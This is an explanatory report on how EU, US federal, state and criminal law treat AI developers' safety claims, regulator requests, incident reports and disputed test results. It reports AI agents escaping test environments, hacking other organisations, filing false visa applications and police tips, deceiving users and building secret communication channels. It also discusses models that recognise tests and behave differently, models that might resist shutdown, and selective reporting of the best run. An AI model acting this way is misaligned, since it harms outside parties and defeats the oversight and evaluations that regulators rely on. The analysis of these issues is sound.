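Several bodies enforce the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the Commission, deals directly with general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is a provider.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the basic duties of all providers. They must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

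The EU places stricter duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models, which it identifies partly by their training compute. These providers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks.

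These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period, so the Commission has to check a model's release date before it can treat a missing document as a breach.

Unlike California's SB 53, the Act's rules for these models contain no general ban on false public statements. A misleading system card is therefore mainly a problem for its developer if it reveals that the developer did not test or document the model properly, or if the developer repeats the misleading claim to the Commission.

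### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

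The word "incomplete" makes the EU rule stricter than the American rule in *Macquarie*, under which investors cannot sue over a pure omission. A developer that receives a request must answer it. If the Commission asks for every test of a model's hacking ability and the developer sends nine of its ten runs, the answer is incomplete, even if all nine scores are accurate and the developer never claims that there were only nine.

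Much depends on how the Commission words its question. If the Commission asked only for "final" results, the developer could argue that the request did not cover a run it had excluded as invalid.

A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for any misleading information they give and can be fined for it.

### The Commission's own tests

If the developer's documents are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

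The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request access to the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, among other things. The request can cover every level of access the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

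The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the developer to recognise an official test and adjust the model's behaviour, as Volkswagen's software did with its cars. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer during at least the previous 12 months.

An evaluation by the Commission can cast doubt on a developer's claim, but a different score does not prove that the developer lied. The Commission may have used another version of the model, a better method or more inference compute. It would still need the developer's records to find out what the original test showed.

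### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to change what it is doing. Springlex, a website that reproduces EU legislation, gives three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which include the basic documentation duties
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
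- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

A developer with a misleading technical file would probably face the first of these, since it could comply by correcting the file. The Commission can use the second only after evaluating the model, so a suspicious document alone is not enough.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

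In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears to show one on first examination.

### How the Commission reaches a fine

The Commission can send requests and evaluate models without opening proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, and must send the developer its preliminary findings before deciding. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The developer can see the documents the Commission relies on, except business secrets and other confidential material.

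An AI developer's reply to the European Commission must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can reopen a case that it dropped because of misleading information.

The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If a developer gave a misleading answer on 1 December 2026, the Commission would have until December 2031. The five years restart if the Commission makes a new request for information or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

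### The same ceiling for a misleading answer and an unsafe model

Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

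The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* applies this ceiling to four kinds of conduct:

1. breaking the Act's relevant rules, including the safety duties
2. failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
3. failing to carry out a corrective measure
4. refusing access for an evaluation

Under Article 101, a misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as a failure to assess a model's risks, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by lying to hide a safety breach. The Commission can punish a misleading answer even if it never proves a safety breach. The article does not make clear whether a developer that committed a safety breach and also gave a misleading answer could receive two fines, each up to the maximum.

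The EU punishes some other misleading information less severely. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, Article 99 sets a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for a company that misleads national authorities about an AI system, meaning the finished product rather than the model inside it. The fines of 7% of turnover that news reports sometimes mention are for other breaches of the Act.

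The Commission can set a fine below the maximum. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the fine must be proportionate. A brief error in one table should therefore bring a much smaller fine than months of concealment.

To fine a provider for any of the four kinds of conduct, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose the developer in the earlier example left the tenth test run out of its answer to the Commission. If managers hid the run, they acted intentionally. If staff overlooked it because nobody had compared the list of tests with the logs, the company was probably negligent. If staff missed it despite careful checks, the answer was still wrong, but the Commission could not fine the company for it.

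This standard is easier to meet than the one for fraud but harder than the FTC's test for deceptive practices.

### Facebook's answers about WhatsApp

The Commission already had a similar power over companies that need its approval for a merger. When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts.

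The Commission concluded in May 2017 that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information in its merger notification and in its reply to a request for information. Facebook said the errors were unintentional.

The Commission found that Facebook had been at least negligent, which was enough under the merger rules, and did not accuse it of fraud. It left its approval of the merger in place because its 2014 assessment had considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts. The fine was for giving misleading answers, and the Commission did not have to show that they had changed its decision.

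An AI developer could face a similar case if it told the Commission that outside experts had tested a model when they had seen only an earlier version. The Commission could fine the developer for the misleading answer even if the finished model turned out to be safe. The maximum fine would be higher than in Facebook's case, where the merger rules capped fines for misleading information at 1% of turnover. But Facebook admitted its breaches, so its case is a weaker guide to how a contested case would end.

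### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models that the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

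Companies that sign the code get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have the same legal duties but have to find their own way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it.

To fine a developer for breaking a promise in the code, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act, because breaking a promise is not one of the four kinds of conduct listed in Article 101. In California, by contrast, a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own safety framework. The difference may be small in practice, because the code's promises describe how to meet the Act's duties. A signatory that skipped a promised test would need to show that it had managed the risk in another way.

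The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. A company that kept most of its commitments could argue for a lower fine, while one that signed the code and ignored it might face a higher one.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had announced the requests by 26 August. She said the Commission had used the powers that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29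 August, which cannot be right because Virkkunen had already announced the requests.

The likely date is Monday, 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and it fits Virkkunen's statement. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published the following weekend, mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

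The Commission sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, outside evaluators' access and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety seem to combine the two sets.

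The AI Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", but companies had to answer them. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send another request to a company that does not reply, and then fine it if it still does not answer.

### Questions about the test incidents

The Commission has confirmed some of its later steps against OpenAI and Anthropic, while others rest on unnamed sources:

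| Date in 2026 | Reported step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Both companies had told the Commission about their first incidents before publishing them | Commission officials |
| October | The Commission formally asked both companies about the incidents | News reports, partly from unnamed sources |
| 6 November | The Commission sent both companies specific questions about the incidents | Virkkunen, on the record |
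| 24 November | Both companies had replied | The Commission confirmed the replies, but the date comes from one small outlet |
| December or January 2027 | The Commission plans to open formal proceedings | Unnamed sources |

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to an official cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). This counts in the companies' favour, because a company trying to hide an incident from a regulator would be unlikely to do that.

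The October step is less certain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed Euronews' account that the companies had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this.

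In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says she confirmed an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, but Constantin notes that she did not name either company.

Virkkunen gave journalists in Lisbon more detail in November. The Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday, she said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had occurred in Europe, and which models were involved. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

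Virkkunen also said that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission would therefore need to find out when staff discovered each incident before treating her earlier remark as a sign that the companies failed to report something.

KultureGeek, the source for the date of the replies, says the Commission had sent each company two requests. These could be the November request and either the reported October request or one from August.

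Bloomberg reported the planned proceedings on 4 December. Its sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If so, the case would initially concern safety duties, not misleading information. The Commission could still open a separate case over the replies if it found that either company had left out an incident or described one wrongly. It has confirmed only the requests and its review of the replies.

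### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

Both companies might argue that the Act did not apply to the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model still in testing, even if it breaks into another company's systems.

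A Commission official said that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico).

This answer makes practical sense, since the exemption exists to protect research and not to excuse its effects on outsiders. But it is hard to reconcile with the exemption's wording, which contains no exception for escapes. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a model that escapes from a test has not been supplied to anyone.

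The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from the models' *development* as well as their use. That duty would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A developer that later sells a model may therefore have to show that it managed the risks while testing it.

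The argument is weaker for a model that its developer never meant to release, which is how OpenAI described the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. If the exemption covers that prototype, OpenAI may have had no duty under Article 55 to assess its risks. A developer would find it hard to use the exemption for a test of a model that customers could already buy.

The dispute matters less for misleading answers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models, so the Commission can request information about their compliance. How they contain models during tests may be relevant to the models they sell. If either gave a misleading answer, the Commission could try to fine it for that answer even if the test was exempt. The company could argue that the Commission had no legal basis for asking about an exempt model. No EU court is known to have ruled on either argument.

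## How do consumer-protection, securities and criminal law reach AI safety claims?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and only three states have laws on frontier models. Other American authorities have to use general laws against deceiving customers, investors or the government. By early December 2026, the FTC was investigating AI developers and at least ten states had sued OpenAI. No authority is known to have charged a frontier developer with fraud over a safety claim.

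### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, and the inquiry became public on 30 September. A senior official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). METR is an independent research group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents.

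METR's inclusion does not imply that it did anything wrong. A developer that cites outside evaluators is asking customers to trust those evaluators, and investigators can compare their findings with what the developer told the public.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, covering marketing as well as safety records. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from unnamed Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not confirm whether they included OpenAI's executives. Engadget had earlier cited a source who said the agency planned to question top executives at both companies and later send demands to third parties. No report confirms that METR has testified. The FTC takes testimony for its own investigations, although CBS News wrote that it could make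 the companies testify before Congress.

Such a subpoena is formally called a civil investigative demand. The FTC can send one to anyone it has reason to believe holds information relevant to a possible violation, not only to suspects. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026) notes that an inquiry does not mean that the companies will face charges. By early November, the FTC had announced no action against either company.

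Besides deception, the FTC can allege an unfair practice, meaning one that causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. An unfair practice need not involve a false statement, so the FTC could challenge weak safeguards even if the developer never advertised them. But the agency would have to show that the incidents injured consumers, and most of the known incidents affected organisations whose systems the models entered.

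Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs from these incidents showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a company that blames a "rogue" model could be giving a misleading explanation. But a model can follow an instruction to solve a test and still take steps nobody intended, so both descriptions may be accurate. It would also be hard for the FTC to prove that calling a model "rogue" is false, because the word is so vague.

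### Three earlier cases about AI performance

The FTC has already acted against companies that overstated what their AI products could do. Three settlements from 2024 and 2025 show the kind of evidence it relies on.

| Company and product | Claim | The FTC's evidence | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, security scanners used in schools | The scanners use AI to detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items | The scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and flagged items such as laptops | No unsupported claims about detecting weapons; some schools could cancel their contracts |
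| IntelliVision, facial recognition software | Among the most accurate on the market, free of racial and gender bias, and trained on millions of faces | No adequate support for the claims; training used images of about 100,000 people and altered copies of them | No claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing |
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text; the company had built the underlying model for academic writing | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence; notices to customers and regular compliance reports |

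Under long-standing FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. A developer that advertises "this model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons" therefore needs a test that supports the figure for the way customers will use the model. If the test used only short requests in English, the claim would have the same weakness as Workado's.

IntelliVision's case suggests that a developer could also mislead customers with a number that is accurate in a sense. It could advertise 10,000 test attacks when its staff had written 100 and used software to reword each one 99 times. Customers would probably assume the attacks were much more varied.

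These cases are weaker precedents for system cards. All three companies made confident claims to sell a product, whereas a system card usually reports many results with warnings about their limits. A developer's sales page is easier to challenge, especially if it omits those warnings. The companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. None had to pay a fine, although a company that later violates such a settlement order can be fined or held in contempt.

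### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate complaints against OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that each filed in a court of their own state. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, which brings the total to nine states.

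Most of the allegations concern harm to ChatGPT users. The states say the chatbot encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They accuse OpenAI of presenting it as safe for young people while knowing about such risks. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska relies on laws including its Consumer Protection Act and one on the design of online services for children. In some complaints, states also accuse OpenAI of collecting minors' data unlawfully and ask for the data to be deleted, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

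In a complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho alleges that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT was "a safe, teen-appropriate tool" and that this increased its revenue. Such allegations fit consumer law well because OpenAI promoted ChatGPT to the public, and a court can ask whether its description matched what the product did.

A smaller group of allegations concerns the safety of frontier models. Kansas describes agents that reached the internet without permission, hacked other companies, deceived users and developed secret ways to communicate. Montana cites warnings from experts and OpenAI that mistakes with AI could cause human extinction.

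The states would find it harder to win a deception case on this second group alone. The organisations whose systems the agents entered were not ChatGPT buyers who had been misled, so a state would have to identify a claim OpenAI made to consumers that the incidents contradict. Idaho also objects to the impression that OpenAI is "a responsible actor", but courts often treat such general praise as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. A specific promise that agents cannot leave a test environment would be much easier to disprove.

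The states also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety, which does not depend on a false statement. They want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A judge who found only that OpenAI had misled parents could order it to correct its advertising, but would have little reason to restrict its research. The nuisance claim offers a better basis for restricting research, although the states would still have to show that the research endangered their residents and explain how a court could tell whether a model was aligned.

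OpenAI's response focused mainly on child safety. A spokesperson said the company had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep improving them because no system was perfect. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

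California's November lawsuit, described earlier, centred on the agents' cyberattacks instead. That month four non-profit groups also sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The complaint cites the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and asks for court orders rather than damages.

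Private groups, unlike the Attorney General, can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The non-profits may be able to rely on that decision, but only for work they did in response to the developers' conduct, not for the cost of the lawsuit.

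### Exaggeration to investors

The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had said it used machine learning and its clients' data to choose investments. It told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data this way, but kept making false claims. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

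Presto Automation was a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the system removed the need for staff to take orders. According to the SEC, people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto had also failed to disclose that another company supplied the technology in some restaurants. It settled in January 2025 and paid no fine.

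The SEC based these cases largely on provisions that a company can violate through negligence, so it did not have to prove a deliberate lie. It resolved them with civil orders, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC also sued him. The following account is what the prosecutors allege.

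Nate promised to complete purchases on any shopping site at the press of a button. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. The automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of workers in a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Saniger knew this, restricted access to the dashboard that showed the rate, and told staff to keep the overseas workers secret.

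Presto and Nate both relied on people to do work that investors thought software was doing. The case against Saniger goes further because prosecutors say he knew the true figure, hid it and used the false one to obtain money. He was also describing how the product worked at the time, not predicting what it might do later.

A safety claim could meet the same description, as when the executive in the earlier example altered a test result before showing it to investors. But few safety results are as clear as Nate's automation rate, so a developer would often find it easier to argue that its claim was true.

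### What a share offering changes

Nate was a private company, so fraud law covers what a developer tells investors even before it lists its shares. Google's and Meta's parent companies listed long before the current AI boom, and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November. It sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, and its offering and private placements together raised more than $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

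The offering makes Anthropic liable under Section 11 for material errors in its registration statement, even innocent ones. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared the statement effective on 18 November. A court would generally judge the statement's accuracy as of that date. The declaration let the sale go ahead but did not certify that the contents were true.

Suppose investors learned that the statement had misreported an important safety result, and the share price fell to $60. A person who had bought at the offering price of $83 could sue for up to $23 a share. Someone who had paid the opening market price of $111.50 could claim no more than that, because Section 11 does not compensate buyers for what they paid above the offering price. If all 980 million shares in the offering qualified, the claims would total about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving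 that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general decline in technology shares.

Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they show they made a reasonable investigation, so they have their own reason to ask how a developer tested its models. The companies that bought shares privately, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5 instead and prove scienter.

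Forecasts also receive less protection in an initial public offering. A statutory safe harbour normally protects a listed company's forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded these offerings from it. Anthropic could still argue that its warnings were specific enough to stop a forecast from misleading anyone.

The filing contains many warnings, including that models might resist being shut down or gain access to other organisations' systems, CBS News reports. The company also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards.

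A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken into its systems and taken data. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented in that case and three similar ones, so the agency may not always take this view.

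Anthropic had disclosed several intrusions by its models before it filed, so a similar complaint about them would be difficult. A complaint would be easier to make if its staff had found a serious incident by 18 November and left it out, or if the company had already released a model without running an important test because it lacked time. Nobody is known to have shown that either happened.

The newsletter writer thezvi criticises the filing on other grounds, arguing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. The second point would matter to investors because, if Anthropic were more willing to delay profitable models than it suggested, shareholders could complain that it had understated the cost of being careful. But a lawsuit would have to identify a misleading statement or omission, and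 an impression of the filing's tone would not be enough.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, went further on the day the registration took effect, accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The statement's supporters included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One of the group's complaints is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate.

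This is a public accusation, not a legal filing. Breaking a promise to supporters is also different from misleading investors. Anthropic changed the policy about nine months before the offering, so people who bought shares in November could have read the new version. They would have a stronger case if the company had told them the old promise still applied.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Infobae reports. As of early December, no SEC inquiry or shareholder lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety statements is publicly known.

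### The White House accord

Federal officials have so far relied on voluntary promises and existing law. In late September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also promised to work to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

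President Donald Trump called the standards "morally binding", but a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The FTC might still be able to act if a signatory falsely told customers that an outside firm had audited its models under the accord. The agency has similarly charged companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe.

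On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads it with several other officials, including Ferguson. A few days earlier, Clayton had said that consumer-protection and product-liability law could already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

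### The demand for incident reports

The Force took a firmer position after Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public State Department form in August and another in May. The department processed none of them. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force told AI companies in a statement to Axios to report security incidents and repair the damage, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

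The statement added that the administration would not tolerate late reports and expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement. But it specified no penalties, as RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes. On 17 October Clayton said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That suggests the earlier demand had not itself created a legal duty. The Force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

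### Could a false report to the Force be a crime?

A false report could be a crime under Section 1001 even if the company had no duty to send it and was not under oath. The statute applies to matters "within the jurisdiction" of the executive branch.

The task force probably has jurisdiction when it collects incident reports at the president's direction, even though it has no regulatory powers. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. The Supreme Court read "jurisdiction" broadly and held that an agency has it when carrying out its official, authorised functions, even if it cannot issue binding decisions. A company might still argue that the task force has no jurisdiction, and no court is known to have decided the question.

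Silence is harder to prosecute than a false statement. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had left out relevant facts when asking for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist. The court ruled that way because no law had required him to disclose those facts. A developer that ignores the Force's demand could make the same argument, unless another law or a contract required it to report.

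Suppose a developer's staff have found five intrusions into government systems. If the company tells the Force about two and says there were no others, the executives responsible could face charges under Section 1001, provided they knew about the other three and the falsehood was material. If it reports two without claiming the list is complete, prosecutors would have to show that the report was misleading in context or that the company had a duty to disclose the rest. A company that reports all five a month late has failed to comply with the Force's demand but has not made a false statement, unless it also lies about when it found them.

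## When does a disputed safety result count as false?

Most of the deception and fraud laws described so far apply only if a developer's statement was false or misleading. That can be hard to establish for a safety test, because two competent testers can measure the same model and get different results.

Whether a developer misreported a safety test depends on exactly what it claimed and whether its records contradict that claim. A different result from an outside tester, or from the European Commission's own tests, does not prove misreporting by itself.

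### Two harmful answers or fourteen

Suppose a developer sends its model 400 dangerous requests and reports two harmful answers, a failure rate of 0.5%. An outside tester also sends 400 requests and gets 14 harmful answers, a rate of 3.5%.

Some of the gap could be due to chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Each tester has also used only a sample of the requests people might make. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit this result, is 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better.

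A standard calculation shows whether chance could explain the whole gap between 2 and 14. Together the testers saw 16 harmful answers in 800, or 2%. If the true rate was 2% in both tests, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) would be

√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The actual difference is three points, so z, the number of standard errors, is 0.03 / 0.0099 ≈ 3.0. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one comparison in 400. An exact method, which suits such small counts better, gives about one in 260.

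Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the requests were independent. If the testers wrote 40 requests and reworded each one ten times, the model would tend to respond similarly to all ten versions, and large differences would arise by chance more often. If this tripled the variance, z would fall to about 1.7, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

Even a z-score of 3 shows only that the two tests probably measured different things, not which tester was closer to the truth or whether either misreported what happened.

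### Why two honest tests can disagree

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), describes many test settings that can change a result. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards, but most of these settings affect both kinds of test.

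The two results may differ because the developer updated the model between the tests, or tested it with filters that the outside tester switched off. The same version can also behave differently on another company's servers, which may limit how much text the model can read at once or store its weights less precisely to save memory.

Test results also depend on the prompts and tools the tester uses. A model that refuses a blunt request might answer the same request inside a story, or give a more dangerous answer if it can search the web. Capability elicitation means finding the instructions, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. A tester who spends a month on it will often find abilities that another tester missed in a day.

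The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. Under pass@k scoring, a model gets credit for a task if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the model scores 10% with one attempt and about 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵).

Testers also have to decide which answers count as harmful, and they often use another AI model as the judge. ISED warns that such a judge can make mistakes that consistently skew the results in one direction. One judge might count any useful chemical detail as harmful, while another counts only complete instructions. The two testers in the example could check for this with little work by grading each other's transcripts. If the developer's judge found only three harmful answers among the outsider's 400, the difference in grading would explain most of the gap.

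A model that recognises a test is harder to detect. It might refuse dangerous requests that look like test questions but answer similar ones that look like ordinary messages. The International Network points out that evaluators cannot rule this out just because the model never mentions being tested. Unlike Volkswagen, which knew its emissions results were misleading, the developer could then publish an accurate count without knowing that it is a poor guide to how the model responds to customers.

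Any of these differences could produce the results of 2 and 14 without either tester making a false statement. The developer's wording still matters. "The model gave two harmful answers to our 400 requests" can be true even if "the model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time" is false, because a general rate also covers conditions the developer never tested.

### Reporting only the best run

Choosing the best of several runs can flatter a safety result just as it can raise a leaderboard ranking. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 2%, so that 400 requests produce eight of them on average. The chance of getting two or fewer in one run is the sum of the chances of getting none, one and two:

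0.98⁴⁰⁰ + 400 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁹⁹ + 79,800 × 0.02² × 0.98³⁹⁸ ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. If the developer does ten runs, the chance that at least one turns out this well is 1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

The developer can benefit without being that lucky. More often than not, the best of ten runs will contain four harmful answers or fewer, which at least halves the apparent rate. All ten runs together would contain about 80 harmful answers in 4,000, close to the true rate.

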